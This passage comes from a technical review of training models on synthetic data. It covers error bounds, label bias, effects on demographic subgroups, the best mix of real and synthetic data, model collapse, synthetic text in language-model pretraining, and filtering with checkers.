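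Because the supports of the synthetic and target distributions barely overlap, coverage can't explain why ordinary training did so well. That success must come from how neural networks generalize to new images, which nobody fully understands.

A simpler experiment shows when ordinary training does fail. It started with identical real and synthetic points, divided into two classes by a line, and gradually moved the synthetic points away. When they moved across the line, one class disappeared from the training data and the error on real data rose abruptly to chance. Near that point, some training runs still had the lowest possible error while others did no better than chance. When the synthetic points moved along the line, both classes stayed in the data. The typical error then remained well below chance even after the synthetic points no longer overlapped the real ones, although individual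 runs varied widely. A developer would have to know where the real boundary between the classes lies to tell which case applies.

### Bounds that depend on the model

Total variation distance counts every difference between P and Q, including those that no model would react to. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that counts only differences relevant to the chosen type of model:

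real error ≤ synthetic error + D + λ

Two models of the chosen type may disagree at different rates on real and synthetic data. D is the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs of such models. The other term, λ, is the smallest sum of real and synthetic error that a single model of that type can achieve. It allows for labelling rules that differ between the two kinds of data.

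Chang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *G2R Bound*, applied this to images from GANs and found that D made the bound too loose. A deep network can usually tell GAN images from real ones, so D is close to 1 and the bound allows any error. They replaced D with the difference for one pair of models, the one the developer has trained and the one that achieves λ. On three collections of small images, their bound followed the real error as the GAN improved, while the older bound didn't.

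Computing the new bound requires labelled real images, both to find the second model and to test it. A developer who has those can measure the real error directly, so the bound is more useful for finding the cause of the error. When Chang and colleagues varied how strongly GAN training tied each image to its label, the real error fell along with λ and showed no relation to the distance term. The error in that case came from the labels, and more realistic images wouldn't have fixed it.

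*Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri et al., 2025) measures the distance between real and synthetic data using the model's outputs instead of its inputs. A model that ignores the last character of a note gives the same output with or without the stray space, so the space adds no distance. Real and synthetic data can therefore look very different and still support a useful bound, as long as the model gives similar outputs on both and does well on the synthetic data.

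However, their bound divides the examples into regions, such as one for each diagnosis, and in its large-sample form it weights the real loss in each region by that region's share of the synthetic data. The rare condition would then have a weight of 0.2% instead of 1%. A group that the generator never produces would have no weight, so the bound could be low however badly the model performed on that group.

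### Wrong inputs and wrong labels

Now suppose the generator writes about the rare condition at the right rate but gives a fifth of those notes the wrong diagnosis. If the errors are random, a model that picks the most likely diagnosis can still learn to get every such note right, because four fifths of the labels are correct. If the errors are concentrated in notes about women, the model may learn to misdiagnose women.

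*Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) separates random from systematic label errors for linear models. Suppose a model learns to predict blood pressure from synthetic notes whose readings have random errors of about 10 units. Averaging over 100 smokers reduces the random error to about 1 unit, and over 10,000 to about 0.1. If the generator also makes every smoker's reading 5 units too high, that error stays at 5 units however many notes the developer uses.

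Ba and colleagues also prove that, in any direction that real data don't cover, synthetic labels alone don't show whether a pattern is true or a systematic error. If smokers have higher blood pressure in the synthetic data, for example, the difference could be an error or could be just as large in real smokers. A developer with no labelled real data has this problem with every pattern in the data.

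With generated images, wrong inputs and wrong labels are hard to tell apart, because the label usually comes from the prompt. If a generator is asked for an X-ray with a fracture and produces one without, the developer can call either the image or the label wrong. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, had two radiologists rate how well synthetic chest X-rays matched the requested findings, on a scale from −2 to 2. Their generator, CompDiff, averaged 0.47, and two others averaged 0.01 and −0.05. A few real X-rays mixed in with the synthetic ones averaged only 0.75, so the low scores partly reflect how hard the judgment is.

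He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained some classifiers on 5,000 real chest X-rays and others on 5,000 synthetic ones, then tested both on 500 real ones. Synthetic training lowered the AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates images with a finding from those without it, by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for both fractures and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). He and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images had lost fine anatomical detail. The exact figures are uncertain because a test set of 500 may contain few cases of the less common findings.

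Text classifiers also tend to do worse without real data. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) describes a comparison on ten tasks, in which training on real text always beat training on text from a language model. The difference was small for tasks with clear answers and much larger for subjective ones, perhaps because people vary more than a single model in how they express and judge opinions. Showing the generator a few real examples improved the classifiers' F1 scores by about 10% on average. In *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection* (2025), malware detectors trained on real samples were almost perfect, while those trained only on generated samples did substantially worse on real malware.

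### Rare classes and minority groups

Overall scores can hide failures on small groups, so *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends evaluating synthetic data separately for each group. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues did this with nearly 490,000 US census survey records, which contained about ten times as many white people as Black people. They trained models on either real or synthetic records to predict income level, then tested them on real records.

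The table shows results for two generators run without privacy noise. AIM can represent fairly complex relationships between attributes, while MST is limited to simpler ones. "Distance" is the average total variation distance over pairs of attributes, and "Loss" is the fall in AUC when the income model trains on synthetic instead of real records. Both are multiplied by 100.

| Generator | Measure | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
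|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one for everyone | Distance | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| | Loss | 0.74 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.48 |
| AIM, one per group | Distance | 1.55 | 1.72 | 2.98 | 3.16 |
| | Loss | 0.68 | 1.18 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| MST, one for everyone | Distance | 7.55 | 6.94 | 16.04 | 16.39 |
| | Loss | 7.94 | 10.36 | 8.02 | 9.93 |
| MST, one per group | Distance | 4.81 | 5.00 | 6.91 | 6.32 |
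| | Loss | 7.29 | 12.69 | 16.17 | 11.43 |

With a single AIM generator, the synthetic records of Black people were three to four times as far from the real ones as those of white people. Smaller groups have noisier frequencies, but the distance for Black people fell to about 3 when each group had its own generator, so noise can explain only about a quarter of the original distance. The income model's losses were much more even across groups than these distances and never exceeded 1.5 points.

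The MST results show that closer-matching synthetic data can train a worse model. Giving each group its own generator cut the distance for Black men by more than half but doubled the model's loss for that group. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the separate generators may have missed relationships that matter for predicting income, even though they matched pairs of attributes better on average.

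They also tested possible causes on artificial data with known distributions. When one group made up only 10% of the records, every method they compared without strong privacy noise reproduced that group less accurately. Groups with more complicated relationships between attributes also fared worse when the generator was too simple to represent those relationships. The two effects added up, partly because some methods chose a structure that suited the majority. Noise added for differential privacy tended to widen the disparity when group sizes differed, since the same amount of noise distorts small counts more.

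Some groups of patients are almost absent from the data used to train medical image generators. In the chest X-rays that Ibrahim and colleagues used, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had only 47 to 92 images each, and many had none for the rarer diseases. Their generator, CompDiff, learns age, sex and race separately so that it can produce combinations missing from its training data. When the researchers removed 16 combinations from the training data and then generated X-rays for them, radiologists rated the results 4.17 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.92 for real X-rays.

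Realistic images can still cover the target poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues drew spheres around the real X-rays, as in the precision measure described earlier, and counted how many contained at least one synthetic image. CompDiff's images fell inside 14% of the spheres, and classifiers trained only on those images labelled 40% of diseased X-rays as having no finding. The two other generators covered 10% and 8% of the spheres, and their classifiers missed 44% and 46% of diseased X-rays, respectively. Classifiers missed fewer diseased X-rays when coverage was higher, but three generators are too few to establish a general relationship.

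A model trained on real data may also fail on a rare class. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 5,831 people in rural Korea, 48 of whom had had a stroke. Classifiers trained on the real records found none of the stroke cases in the test data. Classifiers trained on records from a GAN found some, but their overall accuracy was lower. The GAN's records matched the real correlations less well than those of another generator in the study, so a better match doesn't explain why the classifiers detected strokes. Each test set contained only about five stroke cases, so finding one more would raise the detection rate by about 20 percentage points.

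Some synthetic data cause little measurable harm to any group. In *SynthCraft*, logistic regression models trained on data from two GANs reached AUCs of 0.781 and 0.797 on real US health survey records, compared with 0.818 for real training data, and the pattern was similar across age and ethnic groups. Two other generators did less well. Logistic regression can't behave like the stray-space model because it is a simple model whose score changes steadily with its inputs. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) found that chest X-ray classifiers trained only on synthetic images had the smallest differences between groups in the rate of missed disease. But a difference can shrink because the best-served group does worse, so this result doesn't show that the worst-served group benefited.

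A deliberate mismatch provides clearer evidence of a benefit. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) trained a disease classifier on synthetic images balanced across demographic groups, then adjusted it with 585 real ones. It measured performance by a correlation between predictions and true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Compared with training on all 58,499 real images, this approach raised the worst-served group's score from 0.17 to 0.52 and the average across groups from 0.78 to 0.83.

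## How much synthetic data to mix with real data

Most developers who generate synthetic data also have some real data and can train on both. Adding synthetic examples reduces the random error from a small sample but also introduces the generator's systematic errors. This trade-off is easiest to see when the developer only wants to estimate an average.

### Averaging real and synthetic readings

Suppose a developer estimates patients' average blood pressure from n real readings and m synthetic ones. Both kinds have standard deviation σ, but the synthetic readings are too high by b on average. If the developer averages all the readings together, the expected squared error is

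σ²/(n+m) + (m/(n+m))²·b²

The noise term, σ²/(n+m), shrinks as the developer adds real or synthetic readings. The bias term is (b × synthetic share)².

With σ = 1, the error from 1,000 real readings alone is 0.001. Adding 1,000 synthetic readings halves the noise term to 0.0005. If b is 0.1, the bias term is 0.0025, so the total error is 0.003, three times that of the real readings alone. If b is 0.02, the bias term is 0.0001 and the total error is 0.0006, down from 0.001 with the real readings alone.

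If n is the number of real readings and b is the synthetic data's bias in standard deviations, the best number of synthetic readings to add is n/(2b²n − 1) when 2b²n is greater than 1. With 1,000 real readings and a bias of 0.1, this is about 53, and adding them lowers the mean squared error by only 2.5%. If 2b²n is 1 or less, every extra synthetic reading helps. With 1,000 real readings, this is true for any bias below about 0.022. With 100,000, the bias would have to be below about 0.0022, so a generator that helps a small project can harm a large one.

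The developer could also average the two sets separately and give the synthetic average less weight. With the best weight, synthetic readings never do harm, but any number of them is worth at most σ²/b² real readings. That is 100 real readings for a bias of 0.1 and 2,500 for a bias of 0.02. To choose the weight, the developer needs a rough estimate of b, which requires real readings. The best weight also falls towards zero as the amount of real data grows. In repeated retraining, however, it can stay fixed, as in the golden-ratio result that *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) mentions.

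### A generator fitted to the same sample

So far the generator's bias has been unrelated to the real readings. Now suppose the developer fits a bell curve to the 1,000 real readings and draws 1,000 synthetic ones from it. The synthetic readings centre on the average of the real sample, including that average's error. The squared error of the combined average is 0.00125, compared with 0.001 for the real readings alone. Drawing many more synthetic readings brings the error back towards 0.001 but never below it.

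Such a generator adds no information about P beyond the assumptions built into it, but those assumptions can be useful. If blood pressure does follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of patients are more than two standard deviations above the average. Counting such patients among 1,000 real readings estimates that share with a standard error of 0.47 percentage points, while using a curve fitted to the same readings reduces the error to 0.30 points. The improvement comes entirely from assuming the right shape, and the estimate is biased if the shape is wrong. The developer could also calculate the share directly from the curve, without generating any data.

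*Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) reports a similar effect in regression, where a model learns to predict a number from several inputs. It shows that training on synthetic labels can raise the error even when the labels contain no random noise, because the generator had too little data to learn the true labelling rule.

A pretrained language model, by contrast, has learned from text that the developer doesn't have. Its notes on the rare condition may contain facts missing from the developer's sample, which may make them worth adding.

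### An error floor that more data doesn't remove

A developer who collects more data usually expects the error to keep falling. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse*, prove that it may not if a fixed share of the data is synthetic. In their regression setting, real and synthetic examples have the same kinds of inputs, but the synthetic labels follow a different rule. With n examples in total, d inputs per example and a synthetic share of p, the error of an ordinary linear model is approximately

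σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² measures the random noise in the labels, and c² is the average squared difference between the two rules' answers. More data shrinks σ²d/n but leaves p²c² unchanged, so the error levels off at p²c². "Strong model collapse" therefore means that the model stops improving, which is much milder than the deterioration that "collapse" suggests.

According to the 2024 preprint of *Strong Model Collapse*, a synthetic share of 1% can be enough to cause model collapse. The abstract of the conference version gives 1 in 1,000. Any fixed synthetic share leaves a floor on the error, so neither figure is a threshold. The practical question is when a developer would reach that floor. The table shows how many examples per input it takes for the noise to fall to that level.

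| Synthetic share | Rules differ by one standard deviation (c = σ) | Rules differ by a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 4 | 400 |

Estimating an average is like fitting a model with one input. If 0.1% of the readings are wrong by a full standard deviation, they add as much error as sampling noise only once there are about a million readings. With 1,000 inputs, reaching that point would take a billion examples. If half the data is synthetic and its labels are equally bad, adding more data stops reducing the error almost immediately.

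Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues also study model size, using a linear model as a simplified neural network. The model's inputs are random combinations of the original inputs, and the number of combinations represents its size. Larger models can have a higher error floor because they are better at learning both the true rule and the generator's errors. Once a model is large enough to fit every training example exactly, making it larger may lower the floor but doesn't remove it.

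These results describe a model that fits all its data at once, but neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the model a little after each example or small batch. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) finds the same floor when real and synthetic examples arrive in random order. The floor disappears if the model trains on all the synthetic examples before the real ones, even with the same share of synthetic data. The synthetic data then affect only the model's starting point for training on the real data, and enough real examples will correct any errors in that starting point.

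Li and Zou prove that training on synthetic data first beats training on the real data alone exactly when it gives the model a better starting point. The comparison of starting points counts only errors that would remain after training on the real data. The synthetic data doesn't reduce the sampling noise from the real data. A developer with few real notes therefore has the most to gain from a good starting point but also the least data to correct a bad one.

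### Missing cases and wrong answers

The floor comes from wrong synthetic labels. If a generator labels correctly but omits rare cases, mixing in real data can fix the problem. When a share π of the training data is real, the density ratio between P and the mix can't exceed 1/π, whatever the generator leaves out. With half the data real, for example, no case can be more than twice as common in the target as in the training set. The earlier bound for synthetic data with limited density ratios then applies. Its guarantee may be weak if π is small, but the error it allows shrinks toward zero as the data grow, provided the model class can represent the true rule.

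*A Tale of Tails* works this out for a simple learner that memorizes the answer for every item it has seen and fails on all others. Dohmatob and colleagues assume the pattern of word frequencies described earlier, in which a larger β makes rare items rarer, and a generator that produces only the k most common items. With T synthetic examples, the error is, up to constant factors,

T^(−(1−1/β)) + k^(−(β−1))

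With β = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much synthetic data until the number of synthetic examples, T, reaches about k^1.5. Beyond that, adding more has almost no effect. If the cutoff k exists only because the generator was trained on a finite sample, k^β is about the size of that sample. The downstream model therefore stops improving once it has trained on about as many synthetic examples as the generator had real ones.

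If a share π of the T training examples is real, the plateau ends once the number of real examples, πT, exceeds roughly the size of the generator's training set. After that, the error falls at the usual rate for πT real examples, as if the synthetic ones weren't there. For a generator trained on a million examples, a mix with 2% real data would need about 50 million examples before the real ones made much difference. Dohmatob and colleagues observed the same pattern, a plateau and then further improvement, in a transformer that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

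The formula also shows that a developer with far fewer real examples than the generator was trained on can lower the error by adding synthetic ones, until the error reaches its plateau.

A generator that makes rare items rarer but still produces them slows learning without stopping it. If sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises β from 1.5 to about 2.1, halving the error takes about 20 times as much data instead of eight times as much.

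Buying real examples of the items the generator misses also works, provided they start with the most common of those items. If the generator covers the 1,000 most common conditions, real notes on conditions from number 1,001 onwards restore the normal rate of improvement. Notes that start at number 2,000 leave conditions 1,001 to 1,999 uncovered, which account for much of the model's error.

For ordinary text, however, the generator's wrong proportions act like wrong labels, because a language model has to learn how probable each next word is, and many different words may be correct. A model that trains on equal amounts of real and synthetic notes learns to write about the rare condition 0.6% of the time instead of 1%, and more data of both kinds only brings its estimate closer to 0.6%. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore expect a lasting error floor for text, although real data still improve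 the model until it reaches that floor.

### The best ratio for images

Synthetic data reduce noise but add bias, so the error should first fall and then rise as their share grows. In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) prove upper bounds on the error with this U shape. The number of synthetic examples that minimizes one of these bounds grows roughly as n^(3/4), where n is the number of real examples. By that rule, a developer who collects 16 times as much real data should use about eight times as much synthetic data, which halves the ratio of synthetic to real data.

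Researchers trained models to outline damaged areas in brain scans from people with multiple sclerosis. To 100 real scans, they added between a quarter and eight times as many synthetic scans from a diffusion model. Adding more real scans always improved the results, but adding synthetic scans helped only up to a point and then did harm. This U-shaped effect of synthetic data became sharper when they stopped the diffusion model early, which made its images noisier.

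The diffusion model in this experiment had trained on the rest of the scans from the same source, which were part of a collection of more than 200,000, so its images could contain information that the 100 training scans lacked. A hospital with only 100 scans to train its generator on would probably benefit less.

In another test, the real training scans came from a different source than the test scans. Adding synthetic scans that closely matched the test source improved the results considerably. When the generator matched that source poorly, adding more real scans worked better, even though they came from the wrong source.

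Shidani and colleagues recommend between one and two synthetic examples for every real one. For one data set, their formula predicted a best ratio of 1.96, close to the observed value of 2. But when they rescaled the same pixel values to have a variance of 1, the formula gave 0.12. It is too sensitive to how the data are scaled to replace an experiment.

The best ratio can also be much higher. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) tested 30 ratios of synthetic to real images for training a model that counts the branches of canola plants. Trained on real images alone, the model was off by 1.069 branches on average. The error was lowest, at 0.988, with seven synthetic images per real image, and stayed nearly flat up to 18 per real image. Above about 22, the model did worse than with real images alone.

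The distribution of branch counts across the synthetic images mattered at least as much as the number of images. With 18,000 synthetic images whose branch counts nearly followed the real distribution, the error was 0.927. Using a smoothed version of the real distribution reduced the error to 0.912, perhaps because smoothing adds some plants with unusual counts.

### Language-model pretraining

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compares mixes of real and synthetic data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The real data were unfiltered web pages, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote the synthetic data in three forms. The researchers then measured how well each trained model predicted text from a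 range of other sources.

| Synthetic text | Used alone, compared with web text | Best share in a mix with web text |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages rewritten in an encyclopedia style | No better | About 30% |
| Web pages rewritten as questions and answers | No better | About 50% in small runs, 30% in larger ones |
| New textbook chapters | Notably worse | Often under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |

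With large amounts of data, training on a mix of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web pages reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web pages alone. A mix with one third textbooks began to outperform web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two thirds textbooks remained worse.

Rewriting keeps the topics of real documents and mainly changes how the text presents them. In terms of the chain rule for KL divergence, the topic distribution stays close to that of the web pages, and most of the mismatch is in the wording. For the textbooks, the researchers supplied keywords from web pages, but the generator had to come up with the content, so its gaps and factual errors could affect the result more.

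Rewriting can still lose content. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), web documents averaged 1,243 tokens and their rewritten versions 708, partly because the researchers capped the output at 1,024 tokens. They kept the originals in the training data, both as a separate stream and mixed in with the rewrites.

Laboratories now use trillions of tokens of synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix. The data supplier generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion by rewriting selected web documents. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, for which the developers generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Four of the models trained on a shared set of 22 trillion real and synthetic tokens. The largest model, which trained on 15.1 trillion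 tokens, came first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks in a comparison with four other open models.

These results show that a model trained on large amounts of synthetic text can be strong. It is unclear how much the synthetic text contributed, because neither developer reports a full-size model trained without it.

### Training on synthetic text alone

A model can also do well without any web text in its training data. *It's All Training* (2026) generated almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and other exercises, mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and trained a 600-million-parameter model on them. This model scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests, and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones, than two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF documents.

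The tests consist of questions, as does much of the synthetic data, so the synthetic set may have been closer to the target than the real documents were. The researchers briefly trained the other two models further on conversations and test questions, which should have reduced this advantage but may not have removed it. The synthetic model did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge, as expected given that its data came from so few source articles.

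The researchers also tried to keep the questions varied. When they gave a single large model a rotating set of instructions, its questions fell into a narrow range of phrasings, so they sampled six attributes of each question, such as its type and difficulty, from fixed probabilities outside the model. A fifth of the time, they asked for a question that calls for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that the downstream model wouldn't learn to answer everything confidently.

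The reasoning and answers in this data set came from a smaller model that had learned from a leading language model's output. This is a form of distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger teacher. Distillation can pass on what the teacher learned from data and computation that the developer doesn't have. But the largest teacher isn't always the best. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that models trained on pages rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter model did better than models trained on pages rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter one. Using a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite the pages gave no further improvement, and gave worse results on encyclopedia-style text.

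*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) studies synthetic documents made without distillation from a stronger model. With about a trillion training tokens, the best synthetic share was about 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one. The optimum for the larger model could be higher, because 25% was the largest share the researchers tried. In smaller runs, models kept getting better at predicting text from two collections as the synthetic share grew, while most question-answering scores peaked and then fell.

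This is consistent with the averaging example, where a generator fitted to the same data can't help because averaging already uses all the information in the readings about their mean. A language model picks up only part of what a document contains each time it sees it, and each repetition helps less. A synthetic document that presents related material in another way may therefore teach the model more than another repetition, even though it contains no new information about the world.

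### How the gains fit with the theorems

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* presents its results as evidence against some claims about model collapse. The study fits curves to its training runs to project the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size. Every mix of web and synthetic text had a lower projected loss than web text alone, but the larger share of textbooks did the kind of harm the theorems predict.

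The projection comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters, a scale at which a small floor wouldn't yet be visible, so it is weak evidence about a floor that might appear only with much more data. The language-model experiments also found that replacing a third of the web text with synthetic text made training 5 to 10 times faster. That is harder to reconcile with the averaging example, where replacing real readings with biased synthetic ones, while keeping the total fixed, can only increase the error.

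One difference is that the theorems assume the real data are samples from P. Unfiltered web pages aren't samples from the collections on which the researchers tested the models, so the web text has its own bias. Biases in opposite directions can partly or fully cancel. If real readings were too low by 0.1 and synthetic ones too high by 0.2, a mix that was one third synthetic would have no bias.

Closeness to the test data can't be the whole explanation, at least when it is measured by the frequencies of single words. Web text was closer to the test collections than the synthetic text was, and the best mixes weren't the closest ones. Clear, well-organized text may be easier to learn from. The theorems on regression don't account for this, because they assume synthetic examples differ from real ones only in their labels and noise.

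The theorems and the experiments also address different questions. *Strong Model Collapse* analyzes what happens as the data grow without limit and the synthetic share stays fixed. A developer wants the lowest error possible on a limited budget, so a mix whose error would eventually stop falling may still be the best choice. The developer can also lower the level at which error stops falling by checking synthetic examples before using them, or by changing the mix during training.

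Li and Zou's result suggests putting real data last, but developers may have good reasons not to. In *K2-Horizon*, the later stages of training contain more examples of reasoning, following instructions and using tools. If the target is an assistant that does these things well, ordinary web text is a poor sample of P, and ending training on it could move the model away from the target.

How the best share of synthetic data changes with scale is uncertain. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, larger models tolerated a high synthetic share less well, which agrees with the theory on model size. In *Continually self-improving AI*, the larger model did best with more synthetic data. The results may differ because the alternative to synthetic text was fresh web pages in the first paper and repeated documents in the second.

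A ratio of synthetic to real data that works in a small trial may be wrong for the full training run. *K2-Horizon* chose its mix by predicting benchmark scores at full scale instead of picking the mix that did best in small trials, which led it to use more web text.

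## Filtering and reweighting synthetic data

Developers rarely train on everything a generator produces. They discard some examples or count some more than others, and either choice changes the distribution that the downstream model learns. If a filter keeps example x with probability q(x), the examples that pass have the distribution

Q′(x) = Q(x)q(x)/Z

where Z is the share of all generated examples that pass.

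A filter can remove every error and still move the data further from P. Suppose 60% of patients with a disease have typical symptoms and 40% have atypical ones. A generator writes 2% of its notes about impossible cases, and the rest match those proportions, so its total variation distance from P is 0.02. A screening model then rejects all the impossible notes. Because it also misclassifies many unusual symptoms as errors, it keeps 90% of the typical notes but only half of the atypical ones. Every remaining note is correct, but 73% of them are typical, and the distance from P has risen to 0.13.

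### Importance weighting and rejection sampling

A developer who knows the density ratio can correct the proportions. Importance weighting multiplies the model's loss on each example, ℓ(x), by w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). If Q covers all of P, then

Σ Q(x)w(x)ℓ(x) = Σ P(x)ℓ(x)

so the weighted average loss on synthetic data equals the average loss on the target. In the medical example, each note on the rare condition counts five times and every other note counts 0.992 times. The 20 notes on the condition among 10,000 then have the influence of 100, but they still contain only 20 notes' worth of information, and a mistake in one of them also counts five times.

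Large weights also make averages noisier. A common way to estimate the effective number of examples is to divide the actual number by the average squared weight. For the medical notes, this gives about 9,700 effective examples out of 10,000. If the generator had written about the condition only 0.01% of the time, each note about it would have a weight of 100, and the effective number would fall to about 5,000.

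Rejection sampling uses the same ratio to decide which examples to keep. If the ratio never exceeds M, the developer keeps each example with probability w(x)/M. Putting this probability into the formula for Q′ gives exactly P. With M = 5, the developer keeps all 20 notes on the rare condition and about 1,980 of the other 9,980, so the condition appears in 1% of the 2,000 notes kept. On average, the developer keeps one example in M, which makes the method impractical for correcting every detail of long texts. If the ratio can reach 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, it can reach about 21,000 for the whole document, and the developer would keep only about one document in 21,000.

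Developers usually have to estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier on equal numbers of real and synthetic examples. If it gives example x a probability c(x) of being real, the estimated ratio is c(x)/(1 − c(x)). For a note on the rare condition, the correct c is 5/6, which gives a ratio of 5. This works badly when the classifier can recognize synthetic examples by a trivial feature, such as the stray space in the earlier example, because every synthetic note then gets a ratio near zero, whatever its diagnosis. Estimating the ratio from a few chosen attributes is often better. Even then, 1,000 real notes contain only about ten on the rare condition, so chance alone makes the estimated ratio for that condition uncertain by about 30%.

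Neither filtering nor reweighting can recover an example x that Q never produces. If Q(x) is zero, Q(x)q(x) is zero for any filter q, and reweighting has no example to weight. To get such examples, the developer needs another generator, a different prompt or real data.

### What a checker can extract

Many developers filter for correct answers instead of correct proportions. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) laid the foundation for the theory of such filters. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 5×5 matrices. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true value.

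When the model wrote the most likely token at each step, 20.2% of its answers were correct. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was correct for only 19.2%.

The researchers then trained new models on the first model's answers. Without filtering, even a model trained on 10 million examples, 50 times the original number, was worse than the first model. Keeping only the correct answers nearly doubled the accuracy. The checker in this test knew the true eigenvalues and could have supplied them as labels, so the result shows how much useful material the output contained. In practice, a checker is most useful when checking an answer is easier than finding one.

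### The breakdown point

An imperfect checker may be enough. Suppose there are two possible labels and the generator gives the wrong one with probability p. A filter keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled examples and a share ψ of the wrongly labelled ones. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering if

(1 − p)φ > pψ

which rearranges to

p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues call the right-hand side the breakdown point. They prove that, below this point, a linear classifier trained on unlimited data agrees with the best possible classifier on every example, and that above it the two agree on none.

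A filter that keeps 80% of correct labels and 60% of wrong ones has a breakdown point of 1/(1 + 0.75), or about 57%. Without a filter, the breakdown point is 50%. If the generator is wrong 55% of the time, the filter keeps 36% of all examples with correct labels and 33% with wrong ones, so most of the labels it keeps are still correct. A filter that keeps only 8% of correct labels and 6% of wrong ones also has a breakdown point of 57%, but the developer has to generate ten times as many examples to keep the same number.

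With limited data, the change is more gradual. In simulations with a weak filter, models trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than models trained on more.

The theorem can overstate how well a flexible model will do, because such a model can learn a different rule for each group of patients. Suppose the generator mislabels 60% of the notes on the rare condition and almost none of the others. Among notes on the condition, the filter described above would keep more with a wrong diagnosis (36% of the total) than with the right one (32%). The model could then learn to misdiagnose the condition even though nearly all the training labels overall were correct.

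With more than two possible answers, the theorem can be too pessimistic. In the eigenvalue task, new models began to beat the generator at a breakdown point of about 65%, where selection keeps every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the selected answers were correct at that point. Correct answers may not need a majority because beating the generator is easier than reaching perfection, and because wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another in many ways.

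### When a stronger model selects worse

A developer can estimate φ and ψ before training by running the filter on a small set of examples with known answers. This check is useful because a model's skill at a task does not reliably predict its skill at selecting examples.

Feng and colleagues compared ways of selecting synthetic news summaries for training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then used it to summarize all the articles. They also fine-tuned Llama-3, whose summaries shared more words with the professional ones. Yet selecting the Llama-2 summaries to which Llama-3 assigned the highest probability worked about as well as selecting at random. When they instead selected the summaries to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability, the model trained on them outperformed the Llama-2 model that had generated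 them.

The researchers suggest that Llama-2 assigned higher probabilities to summaries that were easy to learn from, while Llama-3's probabilities were less closely related to the errors in Llama-2's output. The extra articles also contained information that the generator hadn't trained on, which may be why self-selection helped here but not with eigenvalues. Both selectors measured only how probable the wording was. A model instructed to check each summary against its article for errors might do better.

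### Exact checkers and learned judges

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. For valid proofs, ψ is therefore zero and the breakdown point is 100%, as long as the generator sometimes succeeds. But the checker can't show that the formal statement means what its author intended. Tests for computer code are less strict, since a program may pass them and fail on other inputs. If 30% of generated programs are correct, and the tests accept all of the correct programs and a tenth of the incorrect ones, 19% of the accepted programs are wrong.

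Filtering changes the mix of examples even when the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose a model solves easy problems in 90% of its attempts and hard ones in 10%. If it makes equal numbers of attempts at both, 90% of the correct solutions will be to easy problems. The developer can restore the balance by having the model make more attempts at the hard problems and keeping the same number of correct solutions for each, but this won't help with problems that the model never solves.

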